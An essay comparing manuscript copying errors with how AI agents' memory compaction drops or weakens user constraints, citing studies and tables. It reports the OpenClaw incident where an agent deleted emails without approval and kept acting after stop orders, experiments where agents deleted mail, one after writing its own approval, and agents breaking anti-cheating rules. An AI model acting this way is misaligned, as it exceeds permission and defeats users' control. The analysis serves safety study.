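# What manuscript transmission studies reveal about instruction drift in agent memory

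## How scribes copy texts and how agents compact their memory

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, such as reading files and sending messages. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so a long-running agent replaces its history with summaries. These summaries may omit or weaken an instruction the user gave at the start. Manuscript scholars face a related problem, because most ancient works survive only in copies of copies, each with its own mistakes. Textual criticism is the discipline of working back from those copies towards what the author wrote.

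The best-known case of an agent losing an instruction dates from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had given OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, access to her email. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted mail without asking first, although the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue's posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), show that she had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. Most retellings quote the instruction as "confirm before acting", which is Yue's own paraphrase from a post that had close to ten million views by the time *The world's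 largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) was published.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports "hundreds of emails", and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. Yue's screenshot, which Willison describes, shows a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, so "entire inbox" is probably too strong.

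The cause is also less certain than the headlines suggest. None of these accounts prints the summary, so the compaction explanation rests on Yue's own diagnosis. Yue had also tried to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files beforehand and, according to Windows Central, thought she might have missed something. Compaction also can't explain everything in the screenshot, which shows that the agent kept issuing commands after Yue sent three new orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. Those messages may never have reached the model during its run, but the screenshot doesn't settle this. The diagnosis is still plausible, and *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the failure in a controlled experiment.

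### Compaction, step by step

Compaction replaces an agent's history with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes. The history grows with each user message, reply and tool result, and the model rereads it before its next step. Tool results usually take up the most room. In Yue's case, these were the emails.

Compaction starts when the history reaches a set fraction of the most that the model can read at once. Wang and colleagues write this condition as ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens (the word fragments used to measure text), L is the model's limit, and α is the fraction. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400. The threshold varies by product. UK AISI's *Compaction*, the manual page for a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a default of 90% of the limit. OpenClaw's *Compaction* gives 75%,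 or earlier if the program's reserved space requires it.

A summariser, meaning a model and its prompt, then writes the shorter text. The summary depends on what the prompt asks for. One default prompt, printed in full in Anthropic's *Context editing*, has five headings and asks for any constraints the user specified. Another, in Anthropic's *Compaction*, asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and does not mention constraints. In Anthropic's worked example, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand, a cut of about 97%.

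The summary takes the place of the history, and the agent carries on from it "as if it were the original conversation history", in Anthropic's words. New messages pile up behind the summary until the total reaches the threshold again. The summariser now reads the old summary plus the new messages and writes the next summary from those. If C stands for the summariser, H for the first history and N₁, N₂ for the later batches of messages, the chain runs:

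S₁ = C(H), S₂ = C(S₁ + N₁), S₃ = C(S₂ + N₂)

The user's opening instruction appears only in H, so it must pass through three summaries to reach S₃. If S₁ omits it, S₂ and S₃ will too, unless someone repeats it in between.

Real systems reduce this problem in various ways. Pi's *Compaction Reference* describes a coding agent that keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens word for word and summarises only what came before them. This protects a recent instruction for one round, but the next round summarises it with the rest. The UK AISI framework keeps the system prompt and the user's input messages and replaces only what followed. OpenClaw now carries a size-limited copy of the user's active request through repeated compactions. It also leaves the full conversation on disk, where a person or a program can still look it up, though the model no longer sees it.

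OpenClaw also limits the summariser's input to 160,000 characters, about 40,000 tokens. When the history is longer, the program fills half of that space with the newest messages and a quarter with the user's older messages, each cut to at most 2,000 characters. The summary can therefore omit a sentence because the summariser never received it.

To explain why the agent doesn't notice a missing constraint, Wang and colleagues point to the purpose of summarisers, which is to keep the task going by preserving the goal, the state of the work and the next step. A constraint is an instruction that limits how the agent may do its task and stays in force. In their example, a user asks the agent to email Sarah about running late and, from now on, to show every draft before sending anything. Without the second instruction, the task is still complete and makes sense, so the agent has no sign that anything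 is missing. Pi's summary template has a heading for constraints and preferences, and Wang and colleagues connect Pi's prompt with the inbox incident. If they are right, the instruction was lost even though the template had a place for it.

Three other operations also shorten or rewrite what an agent has in memory, and product manuals sometimes call them compaction too.

- **Truncating** cuts off the oldest messages and leaves the rest as they were. The version in UK AISI's framework keeps 80% of the conversation by default and spares the user's input messages. A constraint under truncation is either there in its original words or gone.
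- **Clearing old tool results** removes, say, the text of files that the agent read an hour ago. Anthropic's version puts a placeholder where each result stood and by default keeps the latest three. The user's words stay untouched. In OpenClaw the clearing is only temporary and leaves the saved conversation as it was.
- **Rewriting long-term memory** means editing notes in files that outlast the conversation. Yue's instruction stood only in the chat. Had it stood in MEMORY.md, OpenClaw's notes file, it would have survived the compaction, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains. After the deletions the agent told Yue that it had now written the rule into memory. That helps, though each later edit of the file is a fresh chance to change the rule.

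Unlike truncating and clearing, summarising puts the user's instruction into new words, which makes the comparison with scribes useful.

### Copying by hand

A scribe copies from a manuscript called the exemplar. The scribe reads a few words, holds them in mind, writes them on the new page, then finds the place in the exemplar again and reads on. The University of Helsinki's *Dictation*, an entry in an online lexicon of the field, calls the middle step internal dictation, in which the copyist memorises a passage for a few seconds and then dictates it to himself or herself. (Sometimes the dictation was literal, with one person reading aloud to a roomful of copyists.) Errors can enter at each step. The scribe can misread a letter, remember a synonym instead of the original word, make a slip of the pen, or return to the wrong line of the exemplar.

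A finished copy can become the exemplar for another scribe, who may never see the manuscript behind it. Agent memory is passed on in a closely similar way, but each act of copying works differently. A scribe looks back at the open exemplar every few seconds, while a summariser writes the whole summary in one go, after which the history is no longer in the model's context.

The larger difference is in purpose, since a scribe tries to reproduce every word and a summariser is meant to drop most of them. Scribes were stricter with some texts than with others. According to the University of Helsinki's *Copying of texts*, they usually treated the wording of a prestigious work such as Vergil's *Aeneid* with great respect, but were more likely to make notable changes to the language and terminology of anonymous technical texts. A user's instruction to an email agent is surely closer to a technical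 text than to the *Aeneid*. But even the scribes who changed technical texts most still reproduced them at roughly full length.

Ancient abridgements are therefore a closer parallel to compaction than ordinary copies are. The person who abridged a long work decided what a later reader would need and put it in fewer words, as the compilers of Justinian's Digest did with the writings of the Roman jurists. A reader who has only the short version cannot tell from it what else the long one contained, and neither can an agent that has only a compacted version of its memory.

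This limits what one can borrow. Roelli (2020), in *Handbook of Stemmatology*, explains that the field's methods centre on works of fixed extent, which most scribes regarded as fixed. Similar methods can be applied to looser and growing texts, such as anthologies and commentaries, but these are marginal cases. Summaries are marginal too. They leave words out by design, so a missing word is not in itself evidence of a mistake, as it would be in a copy, and any comparison has to go by meaning. Wang and colleagues measure retention, the share of constraints still present in meaning after compaction, and separately measure compliance, which is whether the model then acts as the constraint requires. Yue's three unheeded orders to stop show that an instruction can have no effect even when it has just been given.

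### Witnesses and their family tree

Textual critics have a small vocabulary for copies and their relations, and it carries over to summaries with little change. Suppose a landowner once wrote to a steward, and the letter itself has perished. Three copies survive, A, B and C, and their descent is as follows:

```
Original (lost):      Sell no land or cattle before I return.
└─ Archetype (lost):  Sell no land before I return.
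   ├─ A:              Sell no land before I return.
   └─ B:              Sell no land before my return.
      └─ C:           Sell land before my return.
```

Each surviving copy is called a *witness*. A *variation unit* is a place where the witnesses differ, and there are two here: "I return" versus "my return", and the presence or absence of "no". The tree is called the *stemma*. The *archetype* is the latest common ancestor of all the surviving witnesses, which need not be the author's original and in this case was already a faulty copy.

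An editor can see by comparing C with A and B that C has lost a "no" and turned a prohibition into an order. Roelli notes that such work can produce a text closer to the original than any surviving witness. But comparing the copies cannot restore the cattle, because they dropped out of the text before the archetype. All three witnesses share the omission, so there is no variation unit at that point.

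An agent's witnesses are its surviving summaries and snapshots, where a snapshot is the agent's memory as it stood after one compaction. In a single run they normally form a single line of descent, because the agent makes each from the one before. A snapshot is useful as a witness only to an investigator who can read it, and OpenAI's server-side compaction returns an encrypted item that is unreadable without the key.

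### Four kinds of change

The University of Helsinki's *Error, types of* sorts all scribal errors into four categories and notes that Quintilian, the Roman teacher of rhetoric, named the four operations nearly two thousand years ago in the first book of his *Institutio Oratoria*. Here are the four, each with a typical scribal slip and what it might do to the constraint "delete nothing until I confirm".

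| Change | Quintilian's term | In a manuscript | In a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | *adiectio* | The scribe writes a syllable twice | "Delete nothing except spam until the user confirms" |
| Omission | *detractio* | The scribe writes once what stood twice | "The user wants the inbox cleaned up" |
| Substitution | *immutatio* | The scribe misreads one word as another | "Check with the user where practical before deleting" |
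| Transposition | *transmutatio* | The scribe swaps two letters or words | "Delete, then ask the user to confirm" |

The categories classify errors by their result. Textual scholars have a second, larger set of terms for the causes, such as an eye that jumps between two similar words, although according to the lexicon critics often use the two sets interchangeably. The distinction matters for agents because different causes need different repairs. A constraint may be missing from a summary because it was outside the text that the summariser received, or because the summariser received it in full and left it out. Omission also needs a narrower definition for agents than for scribes. A summary omits nearly everything, so only the omission of a constraint still in force counts as an error.

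## Instructions that drop out

Textual critics can often tell why a scribe left words out by looking at the text on either side of the gap. The classic case is the eye-skip, or *saut du même au même* ("jump from the same to the same"). The University of Antwerp's *saut du même au même* collects textbook descriptions of how it happens. The same word or phrase appears twice on the page, a short way apart. The scribe copies as far as the first occurrence, looks back at the exemplar, lands on the second occurrence and continues from there, omitting everything in between.

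A partial match between the two phrases can be enough. According to the University of Helsinki's *Saut du même au même*, two words may share only their last letters (*homoeoteleuton*, "similar end") or their first letters (*homoeoarcton*, "similar beginning").

Here is a constructed example, in which someone copies out a list of rules for an email agent by hand:

```
Exemplar                           Copy
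Suggest what to archive.           Suggest what to archive.
Send no reply until I confirm.
File receipts under Tax.           Log every change.
Delete nothing until I confirm.
Log every change.
```

The copyist writes "Send no reply until I confirm", looks back for "until I confirm", finds the same phrase two lines further down, and continues with "Log every change". The copy now lacks two rules, one trivial and the other the most important on the list. They were lost only because of where the phrase was repeated. The copy still reads well, so a reader without the original would not suspect a gap. Numbering the rules would have helped, because the copy would jump from rule 2 to rule 5. Anyone with both versions can identify the likely cause at once, because the missing passage ends with the same words that come just before the gap.

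Like beginnings can cause a slightly different omission. If the second and fourth rules had both begun with "Do not", the copyist could have written "Do not" from the second rule and continued with the rest of the fourth. This would have kept the rule about deleting but lost the rules about replies and receipts.

Haplography is a smaller omission, in which the scribe writes once what the exemplar has twice. University of Helsinki's *Haplography* gives the example of *defendum* for the Latin *defendendum*, with one "end" instead of two. Scribes also dropped a great many single words with no nearby repetition to explain the loss.

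### How often scribes left words out

For two centuries most editors of the New Testament assumed that scribes were more likely to add words than to lose them. In 1796 the German scholar Johann Jakob Griesbach based a rule on this assumption, which was that editors should generally prefer the shorter version where manuscripts differ, because scribes were "much more prone to add than to omit".

James Royse, an American textual scholar, tested the assumption by counting singular readings, which are wordings found in only one manuscript and so probably introduced by its scribe. He examined six early papyri, which he took as a sample of copying in Egypt between roughly 175 and 300. *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts* (Wilson, 2011) reports that Royse's 1981 study found 337 omissions and 130 additions, so 72% were omissions. In a later book, long passages of which are reprinted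 in Articuli Fidei's *The New Testament and textual criticism* (2023), Royse reports that all six scribes shortened the text. He attributed many of the accidental omissions to skips, but found that many others had no such cause and that a few may have been deliberate. Habits also varied between scribes. Peter Head, summarising Royse's work, describes one scribe whose frequent omissions were often skips and another who habitually dropped one word at a time.

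There are fair objections to these counts. Six scribes are a small sample, and the textual scholar Barbara Aland complained that singular readings leave out most of each papyrus. The exemplars are lost, so Royse had to reconstruct what each scribe was copying from, as Logos' *A Fresh Approach to New Testament Scribal Habits* points out. Wilson addressed the small sample with a wider count, covering 33 chapters and manuscripts of all periods. He found 1,712 omissions and 1,088 additions. The share of omissions fell to 61%, but omissions outnumbered additions in every part of the New Testament he sampled.

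In *Simply Come Copying*, Farnes (2019) studied copies whose exemplars survive, which avoided the problem of lost exemplars. In his doctoral thesis, quoted in PaleoJudaica (2018), he rejected Griesbach's preference for the shorter version but didn't confirm the opposite preference that Royse proposed. Farnes concluded that editors should not use length at all to decide which version is older. So scribes did tend to omit text, but the tendency is too weak to settle individual cases.

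Wilson also sorted the omissions by length and checked whether a like ending or beginning could account for each. The percentages here follow from Wilson's counts:

| Words lost | Omissions | Like ending or beginning could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,143 | 27% |
| 2 | 246 | 41% |
| 3–7 | 230 | 57% |
| 8 or more | 93 | 74% |

Eye-skip therefore explains long omissions well but not short ones, and two-thirds of the omissions were single words. Even the percentages attributed to eye-skip are probably too high, because Greek words share so few endings that a matching one will often be nearby by chance.

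Griesbach had made exceptions that cover some of the rest. In the translation that Farnes prints, Griesbach prefers the longer version if the scribe might have thought the missing words superfluous. He also prefers it if they are minor, the sentence can do without them, and their absence would be "scarcely noticed by the scribe when re-reading". The omissions these exceptions describe are closer than eye-skip to what happens in an agent's memory.

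### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues recreated the inbox incident under controlled conditions. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to go through all of them and suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and used Pi's summary prompt. Its delete command worked without separate approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against deletion. The emails totaled about 157,000 tokens, and compaction started at 100,000. A script played the user, telling the agent to keep going and never approving a deletion.

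No session out of 100 contained a deletion before compaction. Afterwards 30 did, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the constraint.

The hundred sessions are not fully independent, because the researchers ran the agent up to compaction only twenty times. They then continued from each of the twenty summaries five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Continue" or "Go on". The constraint was still present in 25 sessions, or five of the twenty summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the constraint was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was present (8%). Twenty summaries is a small sample, but the gap is large enough that the missing constraint was probably the main cause of the deletions.

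In another set of continuations from the same summaries, the script repeated the constraint in its first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete command, and eventually deleted eight emails. Another change in the summary may partly explain the remaining deletions. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, and a reminder to wait doesn't correct that.

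### How many constraints survive

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPACT to measure the loss more broadly. They wrote 15 constraints and inserted each into 50 long histories in each of three settings, usually in the user's first message, which gave 750 cases per setting for most of the methods tested. They then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the shortened text kept the constraint's meaning. Its judgments matched a human checker's on all 50 examples the checker labelled.

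This is the retention they found, in percent:

| Method | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes less important words) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
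| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% average that Wang and colleagues give is the unweighted mean of these 24 figures, and it's a poor guide to any particular system. The open-weight summarisers average about 9% and GPT-5.4-mini about 50%, although GPT-5.4-mini had longer histories and fewer cases. The mean also includes two methods that don't write a summary and lost almost everything.

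The heading for constraints in Pi's prompt clearly helped in the first two settings. It didn't help in chat, where GPT-5.4-mini fell from 98% to 6.7% with the same prompt, probably because chat histories contain far more user messages. A research history contains one or two, so the constraint is easy to find, while an average chat history contains 257 because the researchers made it by joining about 128 separate conversations. Few real users have a chat like that, so the chat figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary use.

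They also tested 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (bug reports or requests attached to a software project) that coding agents were working on. No method retained more than 28.6% of these constraints. Keeping only the last five turns now retained 17.5%, because some agents had restated the constraint while they worked.

Several things affected the odds:

- **Position.** Constraints fared better the later they came. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt in the tool-use setting, retention was 36% for the first user message, 57% for the middle one and 80% for the last one before compaction. Wang and colleagues put this down to distance, because the request for a summary comes straight after the history. Halving the history supports them. Retention rose by 23 points for the first message and by only one point for the last.
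- **Length of the history.** The summary stayed about the same size however much it had to cover. In the same setting and with the same summariser, it averaged 533 tokens for a history of 10,000 and 631 for one of 100,000. At 10,000 tokens the best retention in the tool-use setting was around 90%.
- **Repetition.** Stating a constraint in more than one message helped. Retention climbed quickly up to ten repetitions and levelled off at around thirty.
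- **Emphasis.** With gpt-oss-120b and the Anthropic prompt, a bare constraint survived 9.1% of the time in the tool-use setting. Adding "For the rest of this session" raised that to 18.5%, and "This is an important constraint" raised it to 22%. The two together gave 24.1%.
- **Type.** Preferences, such as using metric units, tended to survive best. Instructions about process, such as searching the web before every answer, tended to survive worst, though the order varied between settings.

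Explicitly asking the summariser to preserve the user's constraints also helped, raising retention on the chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. So part of the loss comes from the prompt's wording, but most constraints still disappeared with this instruction.

Compaction also changed what the agent did. In a test of six of the constraints, where the model could write freely and call tools, it complied 73.4% of the time with the full history. After compaction it complied 31.8% of the time, hardly more than the 27.8% when it never received the constraint. When the researchers put the constraint right after the summary, compliance was 99.7%, so the model could clearly follow these constraints when they were close at hand. Compliance was only 73.4% with the full history, so a long history weakens a constraint somewhat even without compaction.

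### What coding agents lose

Losses appear smaller in real coding sessions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between users and coding agents. They used models to extract the 269 constraints users had given before a compaction and to judge whether the next summary preserved each one. Overall, 19% had dropped out. A second judge model, from another company, put the loss at 24.5%.

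The loss rate depended heavily on the kind of instruction. Feature requirements, which describe what the agent should build, went missing 6.2% of the time. Process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, went missing 35.9% of the time, and scope exclusions, which specify what the agent should leave alone, went missing 36.8% of the time. The last two categories are small (there were only 39 process instructions), and the second judge found a higher loss rate for process instructions than for scope exclusions. Both judges found that feature requirements were lost least often and that the other two were lost much more often than average.

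These sessions lost a fifth of their constraints, while ConPACT lost more than four-fifths. One reason is that ConPACT's constraints often had nothing to do with the surrounding history. In SWE-chat, users gave instructions about the project they were working on, and over a third of those instructions described the product itself. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the constraints from GitHub issues were also related to the work but were often lost. The choice of model and the length of the summary probably matter too.

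Salle and colleagues saw large differences between models in another experiment, where agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The task came with three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary already left out about one of the three rules, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, and later summaries left out more. Averaged over all the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 of the three rules, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

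Like Wang and colleagues, they suggest that a summary tends to keep what the agent needs to continue, which includes the feature it is building but not the folder it should leave alone. The agent can also reread much of what the summary omits about the product in the files, whereas a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

They present this as a hypothesis, and their data can't rule out a rival explanation. A feature comes up repeatedly in the agent's plans, code and test results, while a user may mention an off-limits folder only once. ConPACT found that repetition helps a constraint survive, so features might survive because they appear more often in the history. A fair test would mention one feature and one prohibition equally often and at the same points in the history, then see which survived.

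Losing a constraint did less visible harm here than in the inbox experiment. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again. Among the constraints that did, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had preserved (19%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the program-rebuilding task, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule had broken one before the first compaction, so a missing rule can't explain those. The inbox task was different because the constraint applied to almost everything the agent might do next. The danger of losing a constraint therefore depends heavily on how soon the agent reaches the forbidden action.

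### The same gap from different causes

A summary can leave the same gap as an eye-skip. In the constructed list, a summariser could also have dropped the rules about receipts and deletion and kept the other three. The effect on the agent would be the same, and the gap would be just as hard to notice, because the shortened list reads smoothly in both cases.

The evidence suggests different causes, however. A scribe's skip requires a repeated phrase, so repetition puts the surrounding text at risk, whereas in ConPACT repeating a constraint made it more likely to survive. A skip also occurs regardless of meaning, so it would remove a feature requirement as readily as a prohibition if both stood between two similar phrases. Skips would therefore be very unlikely to produce the sixfold difference in SWE-chat. Summarisers may be selecting what the next step needs or mostly following what the history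 mentions most often, but in either case the form of the words doesn't seem to determine what they keep.

Condensing can also look like haplography. Suppose a user writes "Ask before deleting emails. Ask before deleting events." A copyist who jumps from the first "Ask before deleting" to the second writes only "Ask before deleting events". A summariser may produce the same sentence, or may condense the pair into "Ask before deleting", which loses nothing important. The copyist's slip is always an error, but a summariser's single rule has to be checked to see whether it still covers both cases.

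The small words that scribes drop are harder to match with losses in agent memory. A scribe can drop a single "no", as in the letter to the steward, and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, but a summariser writes a new sentence, so a reader often can't tell which word went missing.

The closest parallel is with Griesbach's exceptions for words that seemed superfluous and for minor matter whose loss a scribe wouldn't notice on re-reading. In both cases the text still makes sense afterwards, so nobody goes back to look. Here too the resemblance is only partial, because a summariser is supposed to leave out what seems superfluous, and errors come from misjudging what that is. Methods that keep only the last few turns are more like a book that has lost its opening pages, since everything before a certain point is gone regardless of content.

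An editor who finds a longer and a shorter version of a passage can check for similar phrases at the edges of the gap. If they are there, the shorter version is probably the result of a skip and the longer one is probably older. A constraint dropped from a summary leaves no such evidence, because the words around the gap are new. Anyone investigating the failure therefore needs the history that the summariser received, or at least an earlier snapshot.

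Genuine eye-skips could still occur when a model copies text word for word, such as when it transfers a list of rules into a notes file. A model generates each word partly from the words it has just written, so after a phrase that occurs twice in the source, it could continue from either place. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Salle and colleagues tested this, because their experiments concern shortened histories, not exact copies. An easy test would be to have a model copy two lists of rules of the same length, one with a repeated phrase and one without. If the model skips, the missing text should mostly come from between the two occurrences of the phrase. The risk doesn't arise when a program does the copying, as when Pi carries over the most recent messages unchanged.

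## Constraints reworded into something weaker

A constraint can survive compaction and still lose part of its meaning. "Delete nothing until I confirm" might become "check with the user before large deletions", which leaves the agent free to delete in small batches. This is harder to notice than an omission, because anyone checking the summary for the constraint will find something similar. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of compaction in a coding agent, points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change what looks settled and how cautious the agent should be.

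Scribes also changed wording they meant to keep. Textual critics have studied these substitutions closely because many of them replace an unusual expression with a more ordinary one.

### How scribes made texts easier

In *trivialisation*, a scribe replaces a rare or surprising word with an ordinary one. Aidan Conti gives an example in Roelli's handbook from an anonymous Latin homily. A ninth-century manuscript has *uidit me ignea rumphea*, "the fiery sword saw me", while a twelfth-century one has *uidit me ignis rubens*, "the red fire saw me". *Rumphea* is a rare word for a kind of sword, and *rubens* is a common word for red. The homily is a translation, and the Greek has the matching word for the weapon, so scholars can check which reading came first.

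Changing a single letter can be enough to weaken a passage. In canto 14 of Dante's *Inferno*, a defiant sinner lies under a rain of fire that does not seem to "ripen" him (*maturi*). Giorgio Petrocchi's edition prints *marturi* instead, so that the rain does not seem to torture him. Marina Buzzoni, another contributor to the handbook, considers this the easier reading because it replaces a sarcastic metaphor with what anyone would expect burning rain to do.

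Several scribes can also simplify the same hard word in different ways. At one point in the Old French *Life of Saint Alexis*, some manuscripts have a word for "lord" or "husband" and another has "his son". The philologist Adolf Tobler argued in 1872 that the original word, which no surviving copy preserves, was *per* in its rare sense of "spouse".

A scribe may also replace a word with a near-synonym. In Lucan's *Civil War*, one branch of the manuscripts has *castra* ("camp") where another has *signa* ("standards"), and either word suits an army halting by the Tiber.

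*Harmonisation* brings a passage into line with a better-known one. For instance, the Lord's Prayer is shorter in Luke than in Matthew, and many scribes added phrases from Matthew's version to Luke's. They probably knew the longer prayer by heart, so the shorter one would have looked incomplete.

Language models can fall back on a huge number of familiar passages. *Constraint Poisoning and Parametric Memory Override* (2026) describes a comparable error by Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model, while it was editing a manuscript on homeopathic literature. The manuscript dated a book "c. 1881". The model kept adding the full publication span, 1879–1891, although it had been instructed to rely only on the source. The dates were correct, but the author hadn't written them. The error stopped only when the instructions banned the string "1879–1891" and required "c. 1881" character for character.

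One manuscript and one old model are weak evidence. If the same tendency extends to constraints, the unusual ones are most at risk of being weakened. If a user asks an agent to show each draft and then wait ten minutes before sending, the agent might store only the stock rule "confirm before sending".

### Why editors prefer the harder reading

Suppose that two manuscripts differ at one point, and that both versions make sense. One has a hard reading, H, and the other an easy one, E. Either the original had H and a scribe changed it to E, or the reverse happened. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

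odds that H is original = prior odds × P(H→E) / P(E→H)

If scribes change a harder reading to an easier one five times in a thousand, and make the opposite change once in a thousand, the evidence favours the harder reading as the original by five to one. Editors call this rule *lectio difficilior potior*, "the harder reading is preferable". It depends only on which change is more likely, so the harder reading doesn't have to be better writing.

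The standard exceptions are cases where that ratio shrinks or reverses:

- **Slips.** A careless copyist can produce a strange reading from a simple one. The second edition of Herman Melville's *White-Jacket* has the phrase "soiled fish of the sea", and a Melville scholar praised the way it joined cleanliness with filth. The first edition has "coiled fish", meaning eels.
- **Plain texts.** Some copyists dressed up simple writing with learned vocabulary. In a text without literary ambitions, the simpler reading may well be the older one.
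- **The author's habits.** Editors usually prefer *castra* in Lucan because he often uses it in this phrase. But as Buzzoni warns, copyists who had learned an author's style could make the text more uniform than the author had left it, so this test can conflict with the harder-reading rule.

A user's instructions to an agent are plain text, so the second exception applies to them. A summariser is less likely to remove a rare word than an awkward condition, such as a demand to wait in the middle of a task about clearing an inbox. If one summary includes the condition and another omits it, the condition is probably original, provided that summarisers seldom invent conditions.

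### A missing "not"

Losing a negation is the extreme case, as when the letter to the steward lost its "no". In 1631 the royal printers in London produced an edition of the King James Bible, later known as the Wicked Bible, that left out the "not" in the commandment against adultery, so it read "Thou shalt commit adultery". The error is an omission, but it has the effect of a substitution. Readers could catch it because they already knew the commandment, whereas an agent that has only its summary can't check a reversed instruction against the original.

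*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) reports a similar loss in a medical example. The passage said that a patient was allergic to penicillin, then gave a rule beginning "Never prescribe". LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting words, dropped the negation when it cut the passage to half its length. The paper attributes this to the tool weighting words by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. However, Wang and colleagues describe LLMLingua-2 as a trained classifier that decides which tokens to keep, so the explanation may be wrong, though the example is still valid.

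A tool that deletes words from a sentence can repeat the printers' mistake almost exactly. A summariser writes new sentences, so it probably loses isolated negations less often, but it can still reverse an instruction by rewording it. In the inbox experiment, a request to suggest deletions became a task to delete.

### The parts of a constraint

Dividing a constraint into parts that can change separately makes smaller changes easier to describe. In "For the rest of this session, never delete any email except spam unless I confirm", the *force* is "never", the *action* is "delete" and the *object* is "any email". The *exception* is spam, the *approver* is the user, and the *duration* is the rest of the session.

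One can then compare the original and the summary by what each permits. The summary is weaker if it permits everything the original does and something more. It is stricter if it permits only some of what the original does. If each permits something that the other forbids, the constraint is merely different. Here are six possible summaries, each with one part changed:

| Part changed | Possible summary | Result |
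|---|---|---|
| Force | For the rest of this session, avoid deleting any email except spam unless the user confirms. | Weaker: the agent may delete an email if it sees a good reason |
| Action | For the rest of this session, never change any email except spam unless the user confirms. | Stricter: archiving and labelling now need confirmation too |
| Object | For the rest of this session, never delete any unread email except spam unless the user confirms. | Weaker: emails that the user has read lose their protection |
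| Exception | For the rest of this session, never delete any email unless the user confirms. | Stricter: deleting spam now needs confirmation |
| Approver | For the rest of this session, never delete any email except spam unless the account administrator confirms. | Different: the administrator's approval now counts and the user's doesn't |
| Duration | While sorting this batch, never delete any email except spam unless the user confirms. | Weaker: the protection ends with the batch |

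All six rewordings are fluent, and a hurried reader might accept any of them as the user's rule. The approver is especially easy to omit. "Never delete without confirmation" no longer specifies whose confirmation counts, so an agent might accept its own check or another agent's.

Making a constraint stricter causes problems too. An agent that asks about every piece of spam may teach its user to approve requests without reading them. *Constraint Poisoning and Parametric Memory Override* describes a real case in which a model was told not to describe the copying of one text from another as "convergence". The model treated this as a ban on the word and replaced the manuscript's central term, "Editorial Convergence", wherever it occurred.

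The effect of dropping a qualifier also depends on the sentence around it. Without "except spam", the prohibition above becomes stricter. But if "you may delete newsletters older than a year" is shortened to "you may delete newsletters", the agent may delete every newsletter. Evidence that models drop qualifiers is therefore not enough to show that they weaken constraints.

### What models do to qualifiers

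There is good evidence that language models drop qualifications when they summarise, although most of it concerns science writing. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without giving a quantity, put a finding in the present tense, or recommended an action.

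One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other treatments. A model's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

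Across all the abstracts, the summaries had about twice the odds of containing a generalised conclusion. For the medical abstracts, these are the percentages that contained one:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
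| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

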